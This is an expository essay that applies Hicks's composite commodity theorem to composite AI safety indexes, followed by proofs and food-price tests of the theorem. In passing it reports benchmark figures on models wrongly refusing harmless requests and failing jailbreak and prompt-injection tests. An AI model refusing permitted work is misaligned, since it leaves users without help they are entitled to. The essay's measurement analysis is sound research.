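# Hicks's composite commodity theorem and composite indexes of AI safety

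## What a composite safety index is meant to replace

A composite index combines several measurements into a single number. Consumer price indexes, credit scores and university rankings are composite indexes, and so are many of the headline safety figures that researchers publish for AI models. A typical one averages tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully, and withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around its safety training. Economists faced the same problem earlier with groups of goods. In *Value and Capital* (1939), the British economist John Hicks showed that an analysis can treat a group of goods as one good so long as their prices keep the same proportions to one another, a result called the composite commodity theorem. The theorem gives an exact condition under which a single number can replace a list, and anyone who publishes one safety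 score instead of a list of results is assuming that the score can replace the list.

A composite index may lose information about the individual tasks it summarizes. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a new family of open language models. The team tested its largest new model and the older K2-V2 on the same 88 chat-safety tasks (K2-V2 completed 87), and another language model graded every answer. Both models had the same average score on a scale where 1 is best.

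| Group of tasks | K2-Horizon | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.800 | 0.637 |

K2-V2 refuses disguised harmful requests more reliably than K2-Horizon, but it also refuses many more harmless requests and is weaker on truthfulness. On two sets of questions about the United Arab Emirates, which the team left out of the average, K2-V2 answered 87.3% and 61.5% correctly, against 92.2% and 66.5% for K2-Horizon. The team wrote of the tie that "Neither single number should be read as 'safer'".

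Ties of this kind are probably common. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for the underlying traits that explain how language models score on eight safety benchmarks. Across 134 models, the correlation between strictness in refusing and truthfulness was 0.01. Since one barely predicts the other, an average of the two will often give quite different models similar scores.

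### Readings and actions

The 88 tasks are safety evaluations, which are tests that score how safely a model (or a developer) behaves. A mitigation is an action taken to reduce risk. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the usual examples: training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and running monitors that read its reasoning before it answers. "Safety measure" refers to both evaluations and mitigations where the difference does not matter.

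The distinction between evaluations and mitigations matters for Hicks's theorem because the theorem is about things that people buy, at a price, out of a limited budget. Mitigations fit that description at least roughly, since they use up money, staff time and computing power, and some make the product slower or more annoying to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards in its tests to more than a year of steady investment. Running an evaluation also costs a little, but nobody buys its score point by point, so a score of 0.918 on jailbreaks has no price in this sense. The cost of raising it to 0.928 would be the price of whatever mitigation was used, and that mitigation may also change several other scores, lowering some of them.

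A reading also differs from the harm it stands for. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them reduce safety to pass/fail rates. They then estimated exposure to different harms by multiplying the share of requests that Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. The model's refusal rates were similar, at 97.8% for requests about self-harm and 95.1% for hateful or toxic ones, but the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. An index that averages refusal rates treats these two shortfalls in refusal as similar in real-world size.

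### Prices, weights and interactions

Five terms recur in the argument, and all of them have ordinary meanings close to the technical ones.

A *price* is what someone gives up to get one more unit of something. A loaf of bread costs €2.

A *relative price* is one price divided by another. If a bag of coffee costs €6 and a loaf of bread costs €2, the relative price of coffee is three loaves. When inflation raises both prices by 10%, coffee still costs three loaves. If the coffee harvest fails and only the price of coffee rises, the relative price changes. Hicks's condition requires relative prices to stay constant.

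A *trade-off rate* is the amount of one thing that exactly compensates a person for losing one unit of another (economists call it the "marginal rate of substitution"). If a tenant would accept ten more minutes of commuting for five more square metres, her trade-off rate is two minutes per square metre. This rate depends on her preferences, whereas the market sets relative prices, and the two can differ widely.

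A *weight* is how much a component counts in an index. If an exam counts for 70% of a course grade and coursework for 30%, one point on the exam offsets 2.3 points of coursework. Weights therefore fix a trade-off rate, whether or not anyone intended it. The K2 battery contains 20 jailbreak tasks and 10 tasks with harmless requests. If every task counts equally, one point (0.01) on the jailbreak group offsets two points on the harmless group, because the battery has twice as many jailbreak tasks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages partly because a behaviour gets extra weight when several similar benchmarks measure it. They add that a model can raise its aggregate score by refusing more of everything, and conclude that any combined score contains a choice about how to value the outcomes. That seems right even when designers choose the weights carefully, and a user of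 the index may still want different ones.

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one measure depends on the level, presence or order of another. A better lock on the front door does little if the back door is open. Similarly, a second filter that catches only the attacks the first already catches adds nothing, even if it works very well alone. Interactions are hard to capture in an index with fixed weights, because the right weight for the second filter depends on whether the first is present.

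### Four decisions

People increasingly use scores of this kind as evidence in deployment, audit and governance, according to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a comparison of five benchmarks. They base four types of decision on the scores, and each type needs different information.

The most visible use of a composite safety index is ranking models. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, including how readily a model answers risky virology questions and how easily pressure makes it give false answers. Scores run from 0 to 100, with lower being safer, and Claude Opus 4.5 led the ranking soon after its release with 33.6. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, averages five benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Grok-4 averaged 0.84 there, despite scoring 0.40 on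 HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A ranking only needs to put models in the right order, but even that is hard to do with a single score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who picks a model for an agent by one safety benchmark. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. On another benchmark, R-Judge, it was the worst at recognizing harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless, getting only 4% of them right.

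A release threshold, unlike a ranking, does not depend on the order of the models, but each model's score must fall on the correct side of a line. Governments could make meeting such a threshold a condition for public purchases, which is one of the uses *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes for its minimum standard. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that a pass/fail label can be useful if what it measures is stable and suitably structured, and if someone has separately justified the decision rule.

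Dividing a budget is the decision most like the one Hicks's shopper faces. A developer must split a limited number of engineers and a limited amount of computing power among refusal training, filters, monitors and human review. K2-Horizon's index of 0.901 doesn't show its developers where to spend the next month. The task scores are more useful, because they show that the model wrongly declined about half of the requests in two hard sets of harmless prompts and resisted only 70.5% of attempts in a prompt-injection test, in which an attacker slips in instructions of their own. To divide the budget, the developers also need to know how much engineering time and computing power each improvement would take.

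Tracking progress means comparing the same developer, or the whole industry, at two dates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies and reports highlights of their progress. Comparing K2-V2 with its successor also measures progress. The average shows none, but the list of scores shows that the successor lost some resistance to attack and became more willing to help, which may or may not be what the developers wanted.

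### When an index misleads

It is easy to complain that an index leaves things out. Every index does, and the omission is harmless if nobody would have acted differently. A useful definition has to refer to a choice. Let $U$ be the decision-maker's own objective, which assigns a value to every option open to them. The options may be models to buy, a yes or no to a release, or ways to split a budget. Let $a_I$ be the option they choose when they know only the index, and $a_L$ the option they choose when they know the full list of measures. The index is misleading for that decision if

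$$U(a_I) < U(a_L).$$

The difference between the two sides is the loss from aggregating. It is never negative, because anyone with the full list can compute the index from it and make the same choice they would have made with the index alone.

Under this definition, an index is not misleading just because it leads a buyer to a different choice than the list would, since the two options may be equally good. Both choices must be judged by the same objective, so an index does not mislead a buyer merely because a critic with other values would have bought something else. The index is also judged against the list rather than the truth, so biased graders or irrelevant tests, which affect both, are a separate problem with separate remedies.

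K2-V2 and K2-Horizon tie on the average, but K2-V2 scores 4.9 points higher on jailbreak tasks and 16.3 points lower on harmless requests. A buyer who considers only these two scores and trades them off at a constant rate should choose K2-V2 if one point of jailbreak resistance is worth more than about 3.3 points of answering harmless requests (16.3 divided by 4.9), and K2-Horizon if it is worth less. A bank that expects determined attackers might therefore prefer K2-V2, while a school that wants a homework tutor might prefer K2-Horizon. If they saw only the average, both would have to choose at random, and each would have an even chance of getting the worse model for its purpose.

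Whether an average of this kind is sound depends on the decision it is used for. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored 20 models in ten domains of risk. The overall leader, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored only 45.5% in the domain of privacy and impersonation. An office that wants a general assistant and cares about the ten domains equally loses nothing by ranking the models by their averages, because the average is exactly what it wants to maximize. (Chance may still have affected the order, since no model was significantly better or worse than any other after statistical correction.) But a clinic that will not deploy any model scoring below 60% on privacy needs to see the domain scores. If it relied on the index alone, with a pass mark of 70%, it would accept Claude Haiku 3.5, because the leader's average must be at least the 20-model mean of 73.2%.

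Researchers on measurement have reached a similar position. Wang and colleagues start from the principle that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) grants that a composite can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but says it cannot show that one model is safer in any particular respect. Safety decisions often depend on particular respects, as the clinic's does, though this limitation matters less to a buyer interested only in overall safety.

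An index that matches the decision-maker's objective cannot mislead, but its designer would have to know what every user wants. Hicks's theorem is attractive because it restricts prices rather than tastes. If the prices of a group of goods all rise or fall in the same proportion, a shopper with almost any tastes, including tastes that no weighted sum could express, can treat the group as one good without ending up worse off. Nobody seems to have applied the theorem to AI safety in print, and it is not obvious that it can be applied. Somebody would first have to define the prices of safety measures, and then find out whether those prices keep their proportions when models, attackers and budgets change. If they do, a developer could plan with one number for the whole bundle of mitigations and lose nothing.

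## Hicks's theorem and its proof

Economists in the 1930s often wrote about "the real wage" or "producers' goods" as if each were one thing with one price. Wassily Leontief examined this problem in *Composite Commodities and the Problem of Index Numbers* (*Econometrica*, Volume 4, Issue 1, 1936). He observed that such terms may be good enough for a loose description, where they simply stand for all goods of a certain kind, but not for drawing a supply or demand curve, which requires a definite quantity and a definite price. He added that the formulas of monetary theory assumed composite commodities had both, as single goods do.

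Hicks published his condition three years later in *Value and Capital*. The second edition (Hicks 1946) states it in words in the chapter on demand and proves it in a mathematical appendix. Hicks needed the condition because he relied on diagrams with two axes, which can show only two goods, while a household may buy hundreds. He put bread on one axis and "money" on the other, meaning everything else the household might buy. He compared money to potatoes. A family roasts some of its potatoes and boils others, and can still rank combinations of bread and potatoes. Similarly, it can spend money on tea or shoes and still rank combinations of bread and money, so long as the prices of those other goods stay the same. Hicks concludes in the appendix that when all the prices in a group rise or fall by the same percentage, the group "behaves just as if it were a single commodity".

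*Wassily Leontief* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) credits both Hicks and Leontief with the theorem. Other writers distinguish two versions. *Does consistent aggregation really matter?* (Shumway and Davis, 2001), a review of research on farm data, associates Hicks with fixed ratios between prices and Leontief with fixed ratios between quantities. Left and right shoes fit Leontief's version because people buy them in pairs, so a pair is one good even if left shoes become more expensive than right ones. Hicks's version also covers goods that people combine in changing proportions. Either condition is sufficient for treating a group of goods as one good, as are certain restrictions on tastes, so a group that fails Hicks's test may still qualify.

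### The exact statement

Suppose that a household buys cinema tickets (good 1), coffee (good 2) and bread (good 3). Coffee costs €6 a bag and bread €2 a loaf, as before, and these two prices always rise and fall together. Each can then be written as a product,

$$p_2 = \theta a_2, \qquad p_3 = \theta a_3,$$

where $a_2 = 6$ and $a_3 = 2$ never change, and $\theta$ (theta) is the price level of the group, which may change as much as it likes. Today $\theta$ is 1. After 10% inflation it is 1.1. Let $m$ be the household's total spending on coffee and bread. The quantity of the composite good is

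$$q = \frac{m}{\theta} = a_2x_2 + a_3x_3,$$

where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the numbers of bags and loaves. A household that buys one bag and three loaves spends €12, so $q$ is 12. After the inflation the same basket costs €13.20, and $q$ is still 12, because 13.20 divided by 1.1 is 12.

Hicks's theorem is that the household can plan with $q$ and $\theta$ alone. There is a function $W(x_1, q)$, which ranks combinations of cinema tickets and the composite, such that the household makes its best choice by solving

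$$\max_{x_1,\,q} W(x_1, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_1x_1 + \theta q = M,$$

where $p_1$ is the price of a ticket and $M$ is the whole budget. This is the ordinary problem of choosing between two goods, with $\theta$ as the price of the second. It leads to the same number of tickets, and the same spending on coffee and bread, as a plan that takes all three goods into account.

The composite is a sum of money at constant prices, which usually differs from the number of items. The basket above holds four items, but $q$ is 12, and a bag of coffee adds three times as much to it as a loaf does. *Price effects on compound commodities* (Minagawa, 2019) also distinguishes total expenditure on a group, which Hicks's theorem concerns, from the total number of units people buy, whose behaviour economists understand less well.

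The weights in Hicks's composite must be the relative prices of its members. The theorem does not justify an index with any other weights, even if relative prices never change. For example, the average over the 88 chat-safety tasks in *K2-Horizon* gives every task the same weight, so it could serve as a Hicksian quantity only if one more point cost the same on every task.

The theorem also assumes that every unit of a good has the same price, however many units the household buys, so there are no bulk discounts. It assumes too that the household's tastes do not depend on prices, as they might if it valued a wine more because the wine was expensive. Hicks requires only that people want the goods, can buy and sell them, and can rank them by preference independently of prices. He applies the same idea to labour, which an economist may treat as uniform when relative wages do not matter to the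 problem. He adds that what counts as one commodity "must be allowed to vary with the problem in hand". For example, an economist may treat coffee and bread as one good when studying general inflation, but as two when studying a failed coffee harvest.

### A proof in two stages

The simplest proof divides the household's decision into two stages, as in Carter's *An Expository Note on the Composite Commodity Theorem* (1990). At the planning stage, the household decides how many cinema tickets to buy and how much money to set aside for coffee and bread. At the shopping stage, it buys the best basket of coffee and bread it can with that money.

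The proof starts with the shopping stage. Let $U(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ be the household's utility, a number that is higher for combinations it likes better. With $x_1$ tickets already in its pocket and $m$ euros to spend, the best it can do is

$$V(x_1, m) = \max_{x_2,\,x_3} U(x_1, x_2, x_3) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(a_2x_2 + a_3x_3) = m.$$

Dividing both sides of the constraint by $\theta$ gives

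$$a_2x_2 + a_3x_3 = \frac{m}{\theta}.$$

Money and the price level now appear only as the ratio $m/\theta$, which is $q$. A household with €12 at the old prices and a household with €13.20 at the new ones can afford the same baskets. If they have the same tastes and number of tickets, they are equally well off. So $V$ depends on $m$ only through $q$, and $V(x_1, m) = W(x_1, q)$. This step would fail if coffee rose by 10% and bread did not, because dividing by a single number would then not remove the price change from the constraint.

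At the planning stage the household knows how much utility each sum of money will bring, so it chooses $x_1$ and $q$ to maximize $W$ within the budget. Since $m = \theta q$, the budget is $p_1x_1 + \theta q = M$, as in the statement of the theorem.

The two stages together do as well as a single decision about all three goods. For any affordable combination of tickets, coffee and bread, the household could have planned to buy that number of tickets and set aside exactly what the coffee and bread cost. In the shop, it would then have chosen that coffee and bread or a basket it liked better. Since the household chooses the best plan in the first stage, its final result is at least as good as any combination it could afford. A single decision can do no worse, because the two-stage result is itself affordable. The same argument works for a group of any size and any number of goods outside it.

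This argument assumes only that tastes determine a best basket for every sum of money. Carter proves the equivalence with calculus, which requires smoother tastes but explains why planning and then shopping leads to the same choice as a single decision. At the best choice, an extra euro adds the same utility whichever good it buys. A household that shops well therefore knows what one more euro for the group is worth, which is the utility it would add if spent on either coffee or bread. At the planning stage, the household compares this with the utility the euro would add if spent on cinema tickets, and moves money until the two are equal. Together, the conditions for the two stages are the same as those for the single decision.

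#### Convex indifference curves

Carter adds an assumption called quasi-concavity, under which a mixture of two combinations of goods is at least as good as the worse of the two. The assumption fails for someone who would enjoy a glass of wine or a glass of beer with dinner, but not half a glass of each.

With this assumption, the composite has the indifference curves of elementary textbooks. An indifference curve joins the combinations that a buyer likes equally well. The usual curve is convex, meaning that it bends towards the origin, because the more the buyer has of one good, the less of the other she will give up for one more unit of the first. To prove that the curves for tickets and the composite have this shape, Carter follows an argument by the economist W. Erwin Diewert. Suppose the household buys the best basket it can under each of two plans. A plan halfway between them provides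 enough money to buy a basket halfway between the two baskets. By quasi-concavity, this halfway combination is no worse than the worse of the originals, and the best the household can do under the halfway plan is at least as good as that. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of the two plans.

Convexity lets a buyer recognize the best plan by checking only small shifts of money between tickets and the composite, because if no small shift helps, no large shift will either. Without convexity, the two-stage split is still correct, but a plan can pass this check without being the best, and a small change in $\theta$ may make the buyer switch to a very different plan.

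#### Tastes that do not separate

Another way to justify a single number is to assume that tastes are separable, meaning that the household's trade-off rate between coffee and bread does not depend on how many cinema tickets it has. Carter begins with a case of this kind because the two-stage split looks natural there, then removes the assumption and shows that the proof still works.

In his account, the split works because the budget line inside the group has a constant slope. If relative prices are fixed, the shop always offers the same exchange, three loaves for a bag of coffee, and the household can work out in advance what it would buy for each number of tickets and each sum of money. The goods in the group may be substitutes or complements for one another, and each may become more or less valuable as the household buys more of something outside the group. The function $W$ takes all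 of these interactions into account. This is the theorem's main attraction for anyone who wants to combine safeguards into one number, since safeguards may well affect one another. It also means that $W$ may be complicated, and although the theorem guarantees that $W$ exists, the buyer still has to work it out from the full list of goods.

### A worked example

A small case shows how this works when tastes are not separable. A buyer has €11 for pancakes ($x_1$), spoonfuls of syrup ($x_2$) and apples ($x_3$), all of which she can buy in fractions. Her utility is

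$$U = \sqrt{x_1x_2} + \sqrt{x_3}.$$

Syrup is worthless to her without pancakes, and the more pancakes she has, the more she values another spoonful. She enjoys apples on their own. Her trade-off rate between syrup and apples is $\sqrt{x_1x_3/x_2}$ apples per spoonful, which depends on the number of pancakes, $x_1$, so syrup and apples are not separable from pancakes. A pancake costs €1. The group consists of syrup and apples, with prices $p_2$ and $p_3$.

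At the shopping stage she has $x_1$ pancakes and $m$ euros. Spending $s$ euros on syrup and $m - s$ on apples gives her

$$\sqrt{\frac{x_1}{p_2}}\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{p_3}}\sqrt{m-s}.$$

This is largest when she divides the money between syrup and apples in the proportion $x_1/p_2$ to $1/p_3$. Putting that division back into the formula gives

$$V = \sqrt{m\left(\frac{x_1}{p_2} + \frac{1}{p_3}\right)}.$$

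At the planning stage, $m$ is $11 - x_1$. She wants the number of pancakes that makes the expression under the root as large as possible, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$x_1 = \frac{11 - p_2/p_3}{2}.$$

The prices of syrup and apples enter this formula only through their ratio. The results for three pairs of prices follow.

| Price of syrup and of apples | Pancakes | Syrup | Apples | Spending on the group | Utility |
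|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 and €1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | €6 | 6 |
| €4 and €4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | €6 | 3 |
| €4 and €1 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 4 | €7.50 | 3.75 |

In the first two rows the relative price is the same. With $a_2 = a_3 = 1$, the function for the composite is

$$W(x_1, q) = \sqrt{q(x_1 + 1)},$$

and it applies at both price levels. When $\theta$ rises from 1 to 4, the composite falls from 6 to 1.5, and a buyer who knew nothing about syrup or apples except $W$ and $\theta$ would choose correctly both times. Her indifference curve for a utility of 6 runs through 2 pancakes and 12 units of the composite, 5 and 6, 8 and 4, and 11 and 3, which is the usual convex shape.

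She buys 5 pancakes in both cases because of her particular utility function, not because the theorem requires it. With other tastes she might buy more or fewer pancakes when the group became more expensive, and $\theta$ would still be the only price she needed to know. The theorem also doesn't require her to buy syrup and apples in fixed proportions. If her budget rises to €21 at the first pair of prices, she buys 10 pancakes, 10 spoonfuls of syrup and 1 apple, so the ratio of syrup to apples rises from 5 to 10. Hicks's condition on prices still holds in this case, although Leontief's condition on quantities fails.

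In the third row, syrup costs four times as much as apples. She now does best with 3.5 pancakes, because pancakes are less useful when syrup is expensive. If she keeps to 5 pancakes and spends the other €6 as well as she can, her utility is 3.67 instead of 3.75. Utility units mean little by themselves, but she would lose the same amount if she chose perfectly with about €0.30 less than her €11 budget.

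A better price index would not have helped her. A statistician could report one price for the group, such as the average of €4 and €1. If she used it with the old function $W$, she would buy 5 pancakes whatever price he reported, because 5 is the best number under $W$ at every value of $\theta$. To choose 3.5, she has to know that syrup has become more expensive relative to apples. The index is therefore misleading for this decision, in the sense defined earlier.

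### Hicks's own proof, and a version for firms

Hicks took a longer route. He started from an equation, originally due to the economist Eugen Slutsky, that splits the effect of a price change into two parts. When coffee becomes dearer, the household is poorer, and it buys less of most things for that reason (the income effect). Coffee is also dearer compared with other goods, so the household replaces some of it with them (the substitution effect). For a good with price $p$, quantity $x$ and substitution term $s$, the equation is

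$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial p} = -x\frac{\partial x}{\partial M} + s,$$

and $s$ is always negative. Similar equations describe how the price of each good affects the demand for every other. Hicks multiplied these equations by the prices and added them up over all the goods in a group whose prices rise in the same proportion. The sum has the same form as the equation for a single good. The group's total cost takes the place of the spending on one good, and the combined substitution term is again negative. So the demand for the group responds to its price level just as the demand for one good responds to its price.

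The pancake buyer's response to the second pair of prices divides into these two effects. Suppose that when syrup and apples go from €1 to €4, someone raises her budget from €11 to €23, just enough to bring her utility back to 6. The substitution effect raises her purchases from 5 pancakes to 11 and lowers her composite from 6 to 3. Taking away the extra €12 produces the income effect, which brings her back to 5 pancakes and lowers the composite to 1.5. The two effects on pancakes cancel in this example.

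Carter finds this kind of proof technically difficult and not very instructive for students, since it works with the behaviour of demand and then needs a further step to get back to preferences. But it yields a result that the two-stage proof does not emphasize. When all the prices in a group fall together, the substitution effect raises demand for the group as a whole. Hicks warns that it need not raise demand for every member, because a household may replace one good in the group with another.

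Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, extends the theorem to firms and drops Hicks's assumption that the functions are smooth. His firm chooses from a set of feasible combinations of inputs and outputs and takes all prices as given. Suppose the prices of a group of these goods stay in proportion, so that each is a common level $p_0$ times a constant. For each choice of the remaining goods, the quantity of the composite is the most net revenue the firm could earn from the group if $p_0$ were 1, and the composite's price is $p_0$. (Outputs count as positive and inputs as negative, so a bakery's group might include both bread and flour.) A firm that maximizes profit using this one quantity in place of the whole group chooses the same plan as a firm that considers every good. As in the shop, the common price level multiplies the group's net revenue from every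 feasible combination by the same number, so it cannot change which combination is best for a given choice of the remaining goods.

Diewert points out that the method restricts the prices a firm faces but leaves its technology essentially unrestricted. This version may be more useful for AI safety than the one for shoppers, because a developer is a firm that buys computing power and staff time to produce safeguards. Even if its filters and monitors depended on one another in complicated ways, the developer could plan with one quantity, provided their relative prices were fixed and it used them as well as possible.

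### What the composite quantity leaves open

A larger quantity of the composite does not mean that the buyer is better off. Suppose that syrup and apples cost €1 each and that the price of a pancake falls from €1 to €0.50. The buyer now takes 10.5 pancakes, 5.25 spoonfuls of syrup and half an apple. Her composite falls from 6 to 5.75, while her utility rises from 6 to 8.13. The composite also hides that she buys half as many apples as before and slightly more syrup. This doesn't distort her choice of how many pancakes to buy, because $W$ already allows for it, but a fruit seller who saw only the composite would badly misjudge his sales.

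The composite is also a poor basis for comparing buyers who face different prices. Take two people with the pancake buyer's tastes, each of whom has 5 pancakes and spends €6 on syrup and apples. The first lives where syrup and apples cost €1 each, and the second where syrup costs €4 and apples €1. If each sets the price level of her own town at 1, each has 6 units of the composite. But the first has a utility of 6 and the second a utility of 3.67, because a unit of the composite buys different things in the two towns. Two AI developers could be in this position if one had cheap computing power and the other had cheap human reviewers. Each might be able to plan its own work with one number, but it would be a mistake to rank the developers by those numbers.

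Finally, the theorem assumes that the buyer spends the group's money as well as possible, an assumption Carter makes explicitly. With 5 pancakes and 6 units of the composite, at prices of €1 each, the buyer's utility can be anything from 2.45, if she spends the whole €6 on apples, to 6, if she buys 5 spoonfuls of syrup and 1 apple. If she always divides the money equally between apples and syrup, she gets 5.61. Equal division also changes her best number of pancakes from 5 to about 4.45, so the function $W$ no longer gives her the right plan. A developer that gives each of its safety teams the same budget every year, whatever their work achieves, would have the same problem even if all its costs rose and fell together.

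## How far relative prices may move

Hicks's condition rarely holds exactly, even when one cost increase affects every good in a group. Suppose a shop adds a €1 delivery charge to each bag of coffee and each loaf of bread. Coffee goes from €6 to €7 and bread from €2 to €3, so a bag of coffee now costs 2.33 loaves instead of three. A 10% sales tax on both would have kept the ratio at three, but many common costs, such as transport fees and per-item taxes, add a fixed amount like the delivery charge. Minagawa points out that such a cost always makes the more expensive good relatively cheaper. Liu and Shumway (2004), in *Testing aggregation consistency across geography and commodities*, write that the conditions of Hicks and Leontief are easy to test but almost never hold in real data.

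### Lewbel's condition

Arthur Lewbel's *Aggregation without Separability* (1996) sets a weaker condition than Hicks's. Relative prices within a group may vary, provided that they are statistically independent of the price levels of all the groups and of income. Someone who knew how expensive each group was and how much the household earned could then infer nothing about relative prices within the groups. Reed, Levedahl and Clark (2003), in *Commercial Disappearance and Composite Demand for Food*, give the example of cheese and milk. If the price of cheese varies more than that of milk, Hicks's theorem does not allow an economist to combine them into "dairy", but Lewbel's might.

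The exact statement uses logarithms. Let $r_i$ be the logarithm of the price of good $i$, and $R_I$ the logarithm of a price index for its group, $I$. The relative price of the good is then

$$\rho_i = r_i - R_I.$$

Hicks's condition is that every $\rho_i$ is constant. It holds if every price in the group rises by 10%, because $r_i$ and $R_I$ then both rise by 0.095. In the earlier example of the buyer of pancakes, syrup and apples, suppose the index is the geometric mean of the prices of syrup and apples. When both cost €4, the index is 4 and both values of $\rho$ are 0. If the price of apples drops to €1 and syrup still costs €4, the index is 2, and $\rho$ rises to 0.69 for syrup and falls to −0.69 for apples.

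Now let $G_I^*(r, z)$ be the share of its budget that a household spends on group $I$ when it faces the individual log prices $r$ and has log income $z$. Under Lewbel's condition, the share as a function of the group indexes and income alone is

$$G_I(R, z) = \int G_I^*(R^* + \rho,\, z)\, dF(\rho).$$

Here $R^*$ lists, for each good, the log index of its group, so $R^* + \rho$ lists the individual log prices, and $F$ is the probability distribution of the relative prices. The formula averages what the household would spend on the group under each possible pattern of relative prices, weighting each amount by the probability of that pattern. These probabilities do not depend on $R$ or $z$, so the average changes with $R$ and $z$ only when the household responds to them.

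Reed, Levedahl and Hallahan (2004) explain in *The Generalized Composite Commodity Theorem and Food Demand Estimation* that the averaged demands keep most of the properties of ordinary demand. The shares of all groups still add up to exactly one, and demand still does not change at all if all prices and income double. A third property, Slutsky symmetry, holds exactly for some tastes and only nearly for others. Under Slutsky symmetry, if the household is compensated for its lost purchasing power, a rise in the price of food has the same effect on the demand for clothing as an equal rise in the price of clothing has on the demand for food. According to Lewbel, the theorem covers several standard models of demand, and it covers any tastes if there are only two groups.

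Hicks weights each good in the composite by its price in a base period, but Reed, Levedahl and Clark show that under the new condition the weights are average relative prices. They add that the composite is the best predictor of the household's actual utility only under a further restriction on tastes.

### What independence achieves

The pancake buyer has a budget of $M$ euros, and pancakes cost €1 each. Let $k$ be the price of syrup divided by the price of apples. Her best number of pancakes, from the earlier formula, is $(M - k)/2$. Suppose that $k$ varies from week to week and is equally likely to be 1 or 4, whatever her budget. Then her average number of pancakes for a given budget is

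$$E[x_1 \mid M] = \frac{M - E[k]}{2} = \frac{M - 2.5}{2}.$$

With €11 she buys 5 pancakes in some weeks and 3.5 in others, an average of 4.25. With €21 she buys 10 or 8.5, an average of 9.25. Each extra euro adds half a pancake, as it would if relative prices never changed. An analyst can therefore correctly predict the effect of a larger budget without ever seeing the prices of syrup and apples.

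Suppose instead that syrup becomes relatively more expensive whenever she has more money, so that $k = 0.2M$. Her demand becomes

$$x_1 = \frac{M - 0.2M}{2} = 0.4M.$$

With €10 she faces a ratio of 2 and buys 4 pancakes, and with €20 she faces a ratio of 4 and buys 8. The analyst concludes that an extra €10 leads to 4 more pancakes. But if her budget rose from €10 to €20 while the ratio stayed at 2, she would buy 9, which is 5 more. A longer record of her purchases would not correct the mistake, because her budget is always larger when syrup is more expensive. An analyst studying an AI developer's records could make the same mistake if the developer's safety budget tended to grow in years when human reviewers became more expensive relative to computing power.

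A similar error occurs when relative prices move with the group's price level. In the earlier example, the rise in syrup's price alone doubles the index and cuts her pancakes from 5 to 3.5. An analyst who saw only the index would infer that doubling the group's price reduces demand for pancakes by 30%, although a proportional doubling would not reduce it.

Even when independence holds, the index gives the right demand only on average. Suppose the buyer with €11 bought 4.25 pancakes every week and spent the rest as well as she could. Her utility would be 5.95 instead of 6 when syrup and apples cost €1 each, and 3.73 instead of 3.75 when syrup costs €4 and apples €1. These losses are small, but under Hicks's condition there would be none. Lewbel's theorem is therefore more useful to an analyst, who can use the index to estimate her average demand without bias, than to the buyer, who would choose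 slightly wrong amounts each week if she relied on it.

### Tests on food prices

To test the condition, economists check whether each relative price moves with the group indexes and with income. Ordinary correlation is unreliable here because most prices drift over the years instead of returning to a fixed average, and two unrelated series that drift often look correlated by chance. Economists therefore test drifting series for cointegration, which means that some combination of the series remains stable. If a relative price and an index both drift but are not cointegrated, economists treat them as independent. If only one drifts, they cannot be cointegrated, and no further test is needed.

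Reed, Levedahl and Hallahan applied such tests to 19 foods that American households bought between 1982 and 2000, sorted into five groups (cereals and bakery products, meat, dairy, fruit and vegetables, and other food). Fifteen of the 19 relative prices drifted. Only one of these, for processed fruit and vegetables, failed its individual test, with a statistic of 5.99 against a limit of 5.74. One or two of 15 tests at the 10% level are likely to fail by chance, so they also used a joint test with a limit of 6.95, which all five groups passed. The same groups failed a test of separable tastes, so the case for combining these foods rests on how their prices behave rather than on people's tastes. Davis (2003) also recommends joint tests in *The Generalized Composite Commodity Theorem*, and found that they supported the theorem more strongly than the earlier method.

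A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tests reject independence only if the data clearly contradict it, and 76 quarterly observations may be too few to do that. Reed, Levedahl and Hallahan found that other groupings of the same foods would also have passed, so a pass does not single out one grouping as the right one. They suggest that the test may be weak, or that the theorem may allow many groupings.

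Other data have been less favourable. Sato (2019), in *Tests of the generalized composite commodity theorem*, used shop checkout records and rejected independence for most dairy products. Ogura (2024), in *Testing the aggregation of goods and services without separability using panel data*, reports support for grouping 51 items of Japanese household spending, but treats cointegration between a relative price and its group index as evidence for the theorem. In Lewbel's own test, cointegration is evidence against the theorem. That seems right, because series that drift together are not independent, so Ogura's result is hard to count as support.

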